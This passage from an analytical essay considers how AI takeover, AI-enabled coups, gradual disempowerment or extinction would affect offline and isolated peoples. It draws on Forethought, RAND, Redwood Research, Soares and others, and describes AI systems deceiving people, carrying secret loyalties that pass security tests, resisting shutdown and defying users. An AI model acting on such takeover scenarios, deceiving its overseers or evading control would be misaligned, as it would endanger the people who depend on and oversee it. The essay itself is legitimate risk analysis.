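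The calculation also assumes that all the AI systems push in the same direction. If one chatbot favours the policy and another opposes it, much of the effect could cancel out. But if a single company's chatbot dominates a region and also writes the radio news, an offline person may hear the same argument from several seemingly independent people, and the shift could be larger than calculated.

### Why influence is not control

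A shift of 2.5 points could decide a close election, but it would leave almost everyone with the opinion they had before and free to act on it. Control requires decisive power, and none of the persuasion experiments showed anything close to it. Even the conversation with the 21-point effect left many participants unconvinced, and they could have ended or ignored it without penalty.

In Rwanda, the extremists behind the radio station RTLM also controlled key army units and the militias, and they killed Hutus who opposed them. RTLM told its listeners that the authorities would not punish attacks on the Tutsi and would treat those who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. Some of its influence therefore came from armed men who could carry out the threat. The broadcasts to the Lord's Resistance Army had no such force behind them in the places where fighters were hiding. They helped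 nearly 300 people to leave, but about six in seven of all those who left would have done so anyway, and the group carried on.

Persuasion through intermediaries is also easy to interrupt. The grandson can lose interest in the chatbot, and a station manager can refuse a script. To get the whole village to do something the villagers strongly opposed, an AI system would need a way to make them comply when persuasion failed.

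Unlike other people who pass on advice from AI, officials already have the power to make people comply. A grandmother who thinks a chatbot is wrong about the rains can still plant when she likes. But if a district officer relies on the same chatbot to decide who owns her field, she can lose the field even if nobody has changed her mind.

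## Could AI take control without reaching everyone?

AI only has to influence the district officer for the grandmother to lose her field. Most political power works this way. A few people give orders, a larger number carry them out, and everyone else adjusts. Anyone who wants control has to win over, replace or defeat the people whose refusal could stop them, and those people are usually a small part of the population. How small a part depends on whether a few humans use AI to seize power, AI systems seize it themselves, or people lose it gradually.

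### A coup with few accomplices

People who plan a coup need soldiers and officials to carry it out, and those people can refuse. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

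Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research organisation Forethought that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. If AI systems did the work of the army and the ministries, a head of government could insist on systems that obeyed one person. Seizing parliament would then no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to take part.

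The plotter might not hold office. A developer could train military robots to be secretly loyal to him, and they could pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup for him. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, they could also pass on this loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that only a few people at a company or in a government could have access to the most capable systems. Those people would have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and their opponents would not.

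Such a coup would need to reach only a tiny share of the population. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. If AI replaced those battalions, the plotters might need only a handful of human accomplices. They would still have to stop everyone who could reverse the coup, such as rival commanders, judges and the engineers who run the power supply. In a country the size of South Korea, that might mean several thousand people out of 52 million. The safeguards in the Forethought report also involve very few people. For example, AI companies would check their systems for hidden loyalties, and governments would buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

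All this assumes that armed forces will choose to hand over so much to AI that human soldiers no longer matter, and they could choose not to. A coup in one country would also leave the rest of the world outside the plotters' control. To rule humanity, the plotters would need a state strong enough to coerce all the others, even though nine states have nuclear weapons.

A successful coup of this kind would put humans in charge, so it would not count as an AI takeover. But plotters who had dismissed their soldiers and officials would already have removed most of the obstacles to one, because nobody would be left to restrain the AI systems if they stopped obeying.

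### Takeover by AI systems and the Rotterdam argument

AI systems that sought power for themselves would have to get past the people who could switch them off or fight them. Chips fail and power stations need maintenance, so until robots can do all that work, the systems would also have to get people to do it through payment, trickery or threats. There might be millions of these workers, but nearly all of them would belong to the connected economy. An offline herder who can't shut down or repair a data centre would matter very little to the outcome.

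The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns about AI catastrophe, supports this view with an example from the Second World War. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, after which the country's 9 million inhabitants came under German occupation. The Observatory was responding to researchers who had asked how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. It argues that conquerors rarely need to do that, because the remaining people give up once the conquerors have shown enough strength and destroyed enough of their opponents' ability to resist.

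The number of deaths is roughly right. According to DutchNews' *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022), the 1,150 people on the official list died over several days of bombing, 711 of them in the main attack on 14 May. Adding the Dutch soldiers who died elsewhere in the campaign brings the total to about 3,300, still less than 0.04 per cent of the country's population.

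However, deaths are a poor measure of how much force the conquest required. Germany attacked with about 750,000 men, or one for every 12 people in the Netherlands. If the Rotterdam ratio applied to all of humanity, about a million deaths would be enough to subdue it, yet the Covid-19 pandemic killed at least seven million people without giving anyone control of the world.

The bombing of Rotterdam led to a surrender because the Dutch had someone who could surrender for the country. A German general had given the commander in Rotterdam an ultimatum to give up the city. According to Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam. The Netherlands surrenders*, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, planned to bomb civilian targets to make the whole country give up, and the planes attacked before the ultimatum had expired. Germany threatened to bomb other cities too. The Dutch commander-in-chief,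 Henri Winkelman, signed the surrender the next day.

Winkelman's order took effect in places the bombers had never touched, because soldiers all over the country obeyed him. But it did not cover the province of Zeeland, where troops fought on for a few more days. The government had also already left for London, where it kept the navy and the colonies in the war.

The occupiers then ran the Netherlands largely through its own institutions, so they could quickly reach the people the Dutch state already reached. Most civil servants and police officers stayed in their posts. An unusually thorough population register helped the occupiers find Jews, and they murdered about three quarters of the country's Jewish population.

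Conquerors who destroy the existing state lose that advantage. In 2003, American-led forces took Baghdad three weeks after invading Iraq. In May, the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay or commanders who could order them to cooperate. An insurgency followed and lasted for years.

Nobody can surrender on behalf of humanity, so AI systems that attacked it would have to get nearly 200 governments to obey them, or enough powerful ones that the rest complied. An attack that wrecked ministries and telephone networks would destroy the means of sending orders to the villages. The systems in the invented country with the mountain villages avoided this problem by leaving the treasury, the police and the army running. The Rotterdam argument works well for a takeover like that one, in countries whose governments can get their orders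 obeyed, but many offline people live under governments that struggle to do so.

### Where a state's orders stop

A ruler can have unlimited authority and still be unable to collect taxes nearby. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. China's emperors had enormous despotic power but struggled to reach most of their subjects. A modern democracy has less despotic power, since it can't execute its critics, but it has enough infrastructural power to deduct tax from their wages before they are paid.

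Armies, too, can control people's daily lives only near their bases and supply routes, in places that produce enough surplus to support the soldiers. Mann notes that they have had little success controlling peasant farming. An army can threaten a much larger area with punitive expeditions, but this achieves less. People far away may pay tribute and not rebel, but otherwise carry on as before.

The highlands of Southeast Asia show how long people could live beyond a state's daily control. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (Scott, 2009) describes Zomia, a region of 2.5 million square kilometres that stretches from Vietnam's Central Highlands to north-eastern India and includes parts of four Chinese provinces. About 100 million people from ethnic minorities live there. Scott argues that many of them descend from people who fled states in the valleys over the past two thousand years to escape slavery,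 conscription, taxes, epidemics and war.

On this account, much of hill life made people hard to govern. They lived scattered across rough ground, moved often and grew crops that suited a life on the move. Steep terrain slowed armies and tax collectors, which Scott calls the friction of terrain. The claim that so much of this was deliberate is controversial, and Scott mentions that some of the scholars the book draws on thought it went too far. There is also little evidence from before about 1500. But whatever the hill peoples' reasons, the valley states had little control over them for centuries.

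Scott warns against applying the argument after 1945. By then, states had what he calls "distance-demolishing technologies", including all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters. Governments also moved loyal people from the valleys into the hills, partly to secure the region's natural resources.

AI could extend that trend. States have often lacked officials willing to live in remote places who knew the local language and could count the harvest. AI systems could translate, estimate harvests from satellite images and direct drones to villages without roads. Somebody would still have to charge and repair the drones, so everyday control would remain expensive.

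The people a state wants to govern can also use its tools against it. Mann gives the example of writing, which began in the bureaucracies of Mesopotamia and strengthened their rulers until simpler scripts let traders and village priests use it to build rival centres of power. Similarly, rebels in Myanmar's part of Zomia have used cheap commercial drones against the army since it seized power in 2021. They captured Lashio, the main city of northern Shan State, in 2024.

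The rebels handed Lashio back in April 2025 under pressure from China. China did not govern the city and sent no army to take it, but it could cause the rebels serious hardship by closing the border. Mann associates this wider, shallower kind of control with punitive expeditions. AI systems in control could treat remote valleys the same way, leaving people to settle their own disputes and plant what they liked as long as they stayed away from mines and power lines.

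### When states and firms no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that requires no conquest. They argue that states and firms serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order to shoot. As AI takes over people's work, governments and firms have less reason to give people what they want.

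When people lose economic power to AI, they can also lose power in politics and culture, which makes further economic losses more likely. Suppose an insurance company replaces 5,000 clerks with AI. Its profits rise, while the clerks spend less and pay less tax. The company uses some of the extra money to advertise and lobby ministers, who listen because they now collect more tax from the company than from its former staff. The ministers relax the rules on automated decisions and praise the company's success in schools and on television. As the public gets used to dealing with AI, a bank finds it easier to dismiss its own clerks. If the clerks plan a protest, AI surveillance can help the police stop it before it starts.

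Attempts to repair the damage can create new dependence. A government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income, which might prevent poverty. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or other resource revenue and can often afford to ignore their citizens. Such revenue doesn't automatically corrupt a government, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But AI could make a government even less dependent on people than oil does, because it could also replace the human guards that an oil-rich dictator still needs.

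Gradual disempowerment therefore has to reach more people than a coup does. AI has to replace many of the workers, taxpayers and soldiers on whom states and firms depend, which could mean hundreds of millions of people. It doesn't have to replace a farmer who grows her own food, sells a few sacks of maize and pays no income tax. If she stops working, her family goes hungry, but her government loses almost no revenue, so she already has little leverage over it.

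A villager who is offline could still lose a great deal if other people lose power. Her village clinic may exist because nurses' unions, city taxpayers and conscripts' families once had enough influence to get a national health service. If those groups lose their influence, the village may lose its clinic, which it never had the power to demand on its own.

Poor people do have some leverage. They pay tax on fuel and soap, they feed nearby towns, and where elections work, their votes count as much as anyone's. They can also cause disruption. In November 2021, India's government agreed to repeal three farm laws after farmers had camped on the roads into Delhi for a year. But many of those farmers came from relatively prosperous states, and their success depended on the government being unwilling to remove them by force.

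Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Miners at Rubaya, in eastern Congo, dig by hand about 15 per cent of the world's coltan, an ore used in electronic components. The electronics industry needed their coltan, but that did not stop the rebel group M23 from seizing the area in 2024 and taxing the trade.

The history of Zomia further complicates Kulveit and colleagues' argument. People fled the valley states because those states wanted them as slaves, soldiers and rice growers. A state that ran on AI would have less reason to raid the hills for labour, so some remote communities might find it less dangerous than the old kingdoms. But it could still want their land, and it would have no use for the people living there.

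### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways for the loss of influence to speed up and few ways for it to slow down. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this makes their account of a smooth slide into disempowerment implausible, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI, and opponents of AI have since gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage its training data.

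Jedlička expects more of this as AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. Societies could split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Opposition could even arise before the technology people fear exists. If enough people believed that AI was about to escape human control, they might force governments to restrict it and so prevent this. Jedlička calls such a break in the course of events a social singularity.

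One of Kulveit and colleagues' examples, the tobacco industry, supports this criticism. The industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, but its opponents eventually prevailed in many countries. In the United States, the share of adults who smoke has fallen from over 40 per cent in the mid-1960s to little more than 10 per cent. Doctors, campaigners and courts used the same links between money, culture and the state against the industry.

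Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people won these fights while others still needed them. A strike of nearly five months hurt Hollywood studios because they could not yet make their programmes without writers. The Luddites faced a government that could send soldiers, and their revolt soon collapsed. With AI surveillance and weapons, a government could break up a movement earlier and wouldn't need to worry about soldiers changing sides. Jedlička mentions the claim that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution, but doesn't explain how a revolution would overcome them.

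This reply is more convincing about the late stages than the early ones. Workers, voters and soldiers still have leverage today, and they could use it to set rules that would protect them after they lose it. Jedlička doesn't promise that they will succeed. A failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and unrest might not come until after a long, gradual decline. Jedlička also accepts that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public thinks.

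Most of the resistance that Jedlička describes involves people in connected societies whose jobs AI could do. The Swing Riots are a partial exception, because the rioters were among the poorest people in rural England. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged these rioters the most effective machine-breakers of the century, since threshing machines did not return on the same scale. But the rioters could put pressure on farmers, who had to employ them if they didn't use the machines, while a family that lives off its own plot has no employer to pressure.

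### Whole countries, or villages inside captured states

Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the technology and public discussion of it. These differences could lead to very different outcomes. But all three powers use AI heavily, so their differences don't suggest that any of them will stay outside an AI-run order.

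Low use of AI among people in poor countries wouldn't necessarily keep those countries outside AI control, because a government can adopt AI long before its citizens do. In 2020, Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to decide which people in poor rural areas should receive emergency payments. The money arrived on basic mobile phones, so recipients didn't need the internet. The programme helped people and humans remained in charge of it, but it shows that the share of villagers who use chatbots is a poor guide to how far AI is involved in governing them.

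A government could refuse to use AI in this way. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such countries would fall behind, until the world's most powerful economies were those whose people had the least influence. But countries that fall behind can still keep their independence, as many weak states have since 1945, even though stronger ones could easily have conquered them. They survived partly because conquest brought heavy losses and wide condemnation, and an AI-run power might not care about either.

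North Korea may be the country most able to stay outside AI control. Almost none of its roughly 26 million people can use the global internet, its officials are human, and it has nuclear weapons. AI systems would find it hard to infiltrate the country through computer networks or to intimidate it. But its people make up only about 0.3 per cent of humanity, and they already have almost no say in how their country is run. Anyone who captured the leadership in Pyongyang would take over one of the most controlling states in the world, even though nearly everyone in it is offline.

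Many offline people live in countries like India, which probably has the largest offline population of any country. India also has nuclear weapons, a large civil service and a biometric identity system that covers well over a billion people. An Indian villager who has never been online may have an ID number in that system and use her fingerprint to collect subsidised grain. Anyone who captured the government in Delhi would gain considerable power over her without having to contact her.

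Capturing the capital would bring less control in places where the state barely functions. The Somali government has never fully governed the countryside where the armed Islamist group al-Shabaab operates, so whoever seized the ministries in Mogadishu would not control the villages under the group's rule. People in those villages can still be within range of somebody else's drones, however. The United States has bombed al-Shabaab from the air for years without governing the villages or trying to.

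## Would human extinction require finding every last person?

AI systems could rule a country while leaving one rebellious valley alone, but they could not cause human extinction while anyone in that valley was still alive. Because extinction would require reaching close to 100 per cent of people, the offline population, especially small isolated groups, should matter more for extinction than for other kinds of AI control. How much they matter depends on how people would die. Hiding could save people from being hunted down, but it would not help if the planet became too hot to live on.

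### RAND's test of the dispersal argument

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published a study of extinction risk for RAND, an American research organisation. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

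The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads, but people live in too many places for the explosions to kill everyone directly. The researchers expect some people would also survive the fallout and the cold years that followed.

The full RAND report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out. The main obstacle was people who already lived in isolation or would isolate themselves when they heard of the disease. AI would have to take further action to reach them. American Samoa escaped the 1918 influenza pandemic by closing itself off and had no deaths from it, according to Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. Neighbouring Western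 Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Unlike influenza, a hostile AI might deliberately target an island that had kept the disease out.

On the third subject, climate, the researchers thought people could survive even if AI sped up ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But they concluded that someone who deliberately overheated the planet could in principle leave nowhere habitable. That would refute their hypothesis, although they could not see what AI would contribute to such a plan. Dispersal gives people some protection from bombs and disease, which have to reach each community, but none from a change to the whole planet.

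The study also lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help and don't notice the plan, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last matters most for remote communities. If an AI still relied on people to maintain its power stations and data centres, killing them would leave it unable to act just when it had to reach the most remote survivors.

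No current system has all four. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

The RAND team chose its three subjects because people commonly regard them as existential threats. A very capable AI might think of something else. The team also imagined an attack on a world that humans still ran and could defend. The Rotterdam argument suggests that AI systems could take control without killing many people. If they had already done so, they could spend centuries looking for survivors of an attack.

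### How many people a catastrophe would have to miss

Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so even an extraordinarily deadly catastrophe would leave more survivors than that.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999% | 830 |

To leave fewer than 3,000 survivors, a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99996 per cent of humanity.

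The percentages can be misleading, because deaths would not be spread evenly. If 99.99 per cent of people died, a city of a million might have 100 survivors, who would struggle to find one another. An isolated village that the catastrophe missed would still have all its families, tools and crops.

Uncontacted peoples alone might exceed the threshold. The largest group is probably the Mashco Piro of Peru, who number about 750 according to *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* (Heath, 2026). If the 196 known groups averaged only 50 members, they would total 9,800 people. An attack could then kill everyone who had ever owned a phone and still not cause extinction. However, the survivors would live in small bands in 10 countries, and most would have no way of meeting, so they might not be able to revive the species.

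Extinction might also come later, without any further attack. The RAND report warns that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If only a few villages remained, a drought or an ordinary epidemic that would barely affect the world's population today could kill everyone.

### Industrial expansion

The RAND researchers concluded that extinction would not be plausible in any of their three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it. Ryan Greenblatt, who is the chief scientist of Redwood Research and wrote its essay on deaths from AI takeover, thinks the most likely cause is industrial expansion, which could kill everyone without anyone intending it.

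A rough calculation shows how growth alone could have this effect. Humanity's power stations, engines and stoves release about 20 terawatts of heat, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. Suppose AI-run industry started at today's level of energy use, doubled it every year, and got the extra energy from nuclear fusion or some other source that adds heat to the planet. After about twelve and a half years, its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight. The Earth would then have to become about 50 degrees Celsius hotter to radiate both into space. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year instead, the waste heat would take about 440 years to reach that level.

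Living somewhere remote would help very little. Turchin and Green suggest that people could survive warming of about 45 degrees in a few places, such as the Himalayan plateau or mountainous islands near the poles. In this example, the industry's next doubling would come a year later and raise the warming to about 80 degrees, so people on the plateau would outlive those in the plains by only a few months.

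This outcome isn't inevitable even if industry grows that fast. Machines also need cooling, and AI systems could build most of their factories in space. Greenblatt estimates that expanding mainly in space to avoid destroying the Earth would delay them by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

AI systems could use fewer resources by letting the Earth become uninhabitable and keeping people in shelters. Greenblatt thinks they could probably round everyone up within a month if their technology was advancing fast. Isolation usually protects people, but here it would endanger them, because the heat would kill anyone who wasn't found and brought indoors. Uncontacted peoples might take the rescuers for another group of invaders and hide from them or shoot at them.

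### The price of sparing people

Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if AI systems take over, but calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The estimate has three parts.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Killing people to gain power or keep it | 5% |
| A wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing | 4% |

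In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, about 35 per cent of people would die on average. This adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll, bringing it to about half of humanity.

The chance of extinction is only 25 per cent because sparing people would take so small a share of the resources available to AI systems. In the long run, those systems could use the resources of vast numbers of galaxies. Stopping to build shelters for people would probably delay their expansion by less than a month. Some galaxies would become unreachable during the delay, because galaxies are slowly drifting away. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually obtain. Keeping only digital copies of people's minds would take even less, perhaps a trillionth, but Greenblatt counts that as death if the people copied would object to it even on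 reflection.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have the slight motive needed to spare people, given how little they would give up by doing so. They might care a little about people, or someone else, such as an alien civilisation they met later, might give them something in return. Greenblatt also includes deals with civilisations they could never contact, which each side would keep because it had worked out what the other would do. In a later comment, Greenblatt attributes about 40 per cent of the hope to the AI systems' own concern and 60 per cent to these kinds of trade, so much of the optimism depends on beings that nobody has observed.

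On Greenblatt's figures, there is also about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive to save people would not be enough. An impatient AI might care so much about the present that a month's delay seemed a great loss. Several AI systems might be racing one another, and any that stopped to build shelters would lose most of its share to the others. Or an AI might mean to protect people but never get round to it, as human organisations often neglect small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main business.

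After discussing the essay with its readers online, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent. The revised estimate also gave a 25 per cent chance of something effectively like extinction. If that second figure also refers to industrial expansion alone, the total risk of extinction rises to about a third. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, warns that the whole subject is deeply uncertain, and Greenblatt's ten-point revision is consistent with that.

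### Why Soares expects everyone to die

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI systems would kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It would use the energy in forests, animals and human bodies to expand slightly faster. Even if it left them alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect energy. It would also have a reason to kill people for its own safety, because a civilisation that had built one superhuman AI could build another.

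Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses exist mostly because some people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, makes the same argument in *Transcript*, a podcast interview. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only very slightly about people to spare them. But he thinks even slight caring would require everything that caring involves, just as a computer that ran Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time would still need all of Windows 11. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, adds that behaving nicely 95 per cent of the time does not make an AI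 95 per cent nice. It may have other reasons for behaving nicely, and those reasons could lead it to behave very differently once it had more power.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, disagreed in a comment under Soares's post. He puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99. He argues that a trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and that human societies readily spend far more than that on animals, fictional characters and gods that many of their members don't believe in. He knows of no plausible account of AI minds that would justify confidence that they wouldn't care about humans at all. He thinks the more likely causes of death are wars between AI systems, weak systems that kill people because they have no other way to control them, and AI systems with some particular use for the Earth.

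A reader of the Redwood Research essay objected that an AI might slightly prefer a universe with humans in it and still give them nothing, because even a billionth of its resources could be a whole galaxy that it would rather use for something else. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that some kinds of caring do work like setting aside a share of a budget. For example, most people wouldn't wipe out an alien species for its resources, however large the gain, if leaving it alone meant giving up only a tiny fraction of what they had.

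Humans show both kinds of caring. A driver who would be sorry to kill a hedgehog still takes the car, but may also give a fixed share of every pay rise to charity. Nobody yet knows how to tell which kind, if either, an AI would have after taking over, so it is hard to justify much confidence in either figure, 99 per cent or 25 per cent.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, argues that AI is unlikely to kill around half of humanity. Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superhuman AI kills less than 1 per cent of people, and an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers extinction and cases where AI keeps a tiny number of people in something like a zoo. If AI takes over, Levin puts expected deaths at about 89 per cent of humanity.

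That figure is much higher than Greenblatt's 50 per cent, but the two figures probably measure different things. Levin seems to have counted a case as a takeover only if more than 1 per cent of people die, which happens in 37 of every 100 cases. If practically everyone dies in 29 of those 37 and half of humanity dies in the other eight, the average death toll is 33 out of 37, or 89 per cent. Greenblatt's definition also includes takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If 30 of Levin's other 63 cases were takeovers of that sort, the average would be 33 out of 67, or 49 per cent. Levin and Greenblatt might then agree about the average death toll and disagree only about how the deaths are distributed across takeovers.

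Levin mainly argues that people would fight back. Faced with boiling oceans, they would either defeat the AI early or force it to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids would keep deaths low while they worked, and deaths would soar once they failed. Levin compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody. In about half of those that do kill people, everyone on board dies.

The comparison works better for some causes of death than for others. Everyone on an aeroplane hits the ground together, but a bomb on Tokyo would not harm the 240 people on Tristan da Cunha, so dispersal makes it more likely that some people survive attacks of that kind. The comparison suits industrial expansion better, since everyone on Earth shares one atmosphere. Even then, people could die at very different rates for a while, because heat that killed farmers in the tropics might at first be bearable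 in Norway.

The argument about resistance also applies mainly to people who can resist. An AI fighting armies and saboteurs might decide to destroy every industrial country, but it would have much less reason to attack herders who didn't know there was a war.

Levin doubts, however, that a dangerous AI would weigh its reasons so carefully. When current systems defy their users, Levin says, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona, and more powerful ones might do the same. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so badly damaged its own interests, so the ease of sparing them or the difficulty of hunting them down would be a poor guide to what it did.

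### Is a small group worth hunting?

Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might leave small groups in remote places alone if they posed no immediate risk to its interests and finding them would take too many resources, though it could later decide otherwise. They also imagine an army of drones that receives a faulty command and attacks people indiscriminately. People on islands without robots could wait until the drones ran out of fuel or ammunition.

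Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more pessimistic. Beckstead groups runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" scenario, in which even purpose-built shelters would be of little use because such a powerful enemy could easily destroy any survivors. For lesser catastrophes, Beckstead regards isolated peoples as a real safeguard because they know how to live without modern technology and it would be very hard to kill all of them at once.

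Neither work estimates the resources a search would require, and each could be right about a different stage of a takeover. Suppose that searching every forest and island would take 1 per cent of the first year's output of AI-run industry. If output doubled every year, the same search would take about 0.001 per cent of annual output after ten years. Hunting down a group of survivors could therefore be impractical at first but become practical within a generation.

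The benefit of hunting the group would probably shrink too. Soares argues that people might build a rival AI, which is a reason to fear engineers, chip factories and the states that protect them, but little reason to fear 50 people with bows.

An AI might still worry that the group's distant descendants would build cities and computers of their own, but it could monitor them. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring everyone well enough to stop them building a competing AI, especially if they tried to evade the monitoring. But another commenter under the same post argues that several AI guards for every living person would take up a negligible share of an advanced civilisation's resources. A village without electricity would need far less monitoring, because its inhabitants would take generations to build a computer and the guards would almost certainly notice early steps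 such as mining copper.

Remote people therefore have some protection from a calculating AI because they pose so little threat to it. That protection is weakest where the AI wants the land they live on or its resources.

### What uncontacted peoples already face

Uncontacted peoples have long faced stronger outsiders who want something on their land. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, companies dig up the forest of the Hongana Manyawa for nickel, which goes into batteries for electric cars. *Uncontacted Indigenous group under threat from nickel mining* (Heath, 2026) reports that the mining could wipe out the uncontacted members of this people. Few people who buy those cars have heard of the Hongana Manyawa, so hardly any could wish them harm.

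Survival International calculates that resource extraction threatens 96 per cent of uncontacted groups. Logging directly threatens nearly 65 per cent of them, mining more than 40 per cent and large-scale farming more than 20 per cent. The organisation warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nobody stops the activities that threaten them. The forecast comes from a campaigner, but it concerns specific groups and specific mines, roads and sawmills.

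Disease causes many of the deaths. According to Survival, it typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon, because they have no immunity to common infections. The danger can last long after first contact. Mongabay's *Drought and state neglect deepen health crisis for Peru’s recently contacted Matsés* (2026) describes severe outbreaks among the Matsés, made worse by drought and the state's failure to help.

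These deaths support Greenblatt's argument that a powerful group can destroy a weaker one as a by-product of pursuing its own goals. They also count somewhat against Levin's expectation that AI would kill either very few people or nearly everyone, since epidemics after contact have often killed most of a people and left some alive. But the comparison with AI is imperfect because machines don't catch and spread diseases like measles. They could kill people by taking their land, water or air, which would be slower than an epidemic in some places and more thorough in others.

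Uncontacted peoples also have allies in the societies that threaten them. International law recognises their ownership of their land and their right to refuse contact. Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026) reports that officials of Brazil's Indigenous agency spent 60 days in June and July 2026 marking the borders of a 411,000-hectare territory for the isolated Kawahiva. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that when about 20 isolated Awá approached a Guajajara village on 16 November, Indigenous groups and activists mobilised out of concern for the Awá's safety. Some Guajajara already patrol the forest they share with the Awá to keep loggers out.

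The Kawahiva territory is about one part in 2,000 of Brazil's land, yet marking it out took decades. Heath reports that Peru's government has blocked a proposal to protect the territory of the Mashco Piro. In September, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights heard claims that Peru had violated the rights of the Mashco Piro and two other peoples, according to Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026). A state may therefore fail to spare a small people even when doing so takes little, is popular and is required by law. This resembles Greenblatt's case of an AI that means to protect people but never gets round to it.

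After an AI takeover, no human court or government could overrule the industry. People in remote places would need allies among the AI systems, or someone who could pay those systems to leave them alone. They would also lose a protection that nobody had to grant them, which comes from having the same physical needs as the people who threaten them. Loggers and miners need breathable air and a climate in which crops grow, so they can't make the whole planet unliveable for the Awá without making it unliveable for themselves.

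## How far do offline people depend on the connected world?

Most offline people need things that come from factories, ports and offices full of computers. The uncontacted Awá and Mashco Piro, who take little or nothing from outside, are rare exceptions. People can wait much longer for some of these things than for others. A block of flats can lose its water within hours of a power cut, while a farmer who has just fertilised her field may not need more fertiliser until next year.

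### Food, fertiliser and seed

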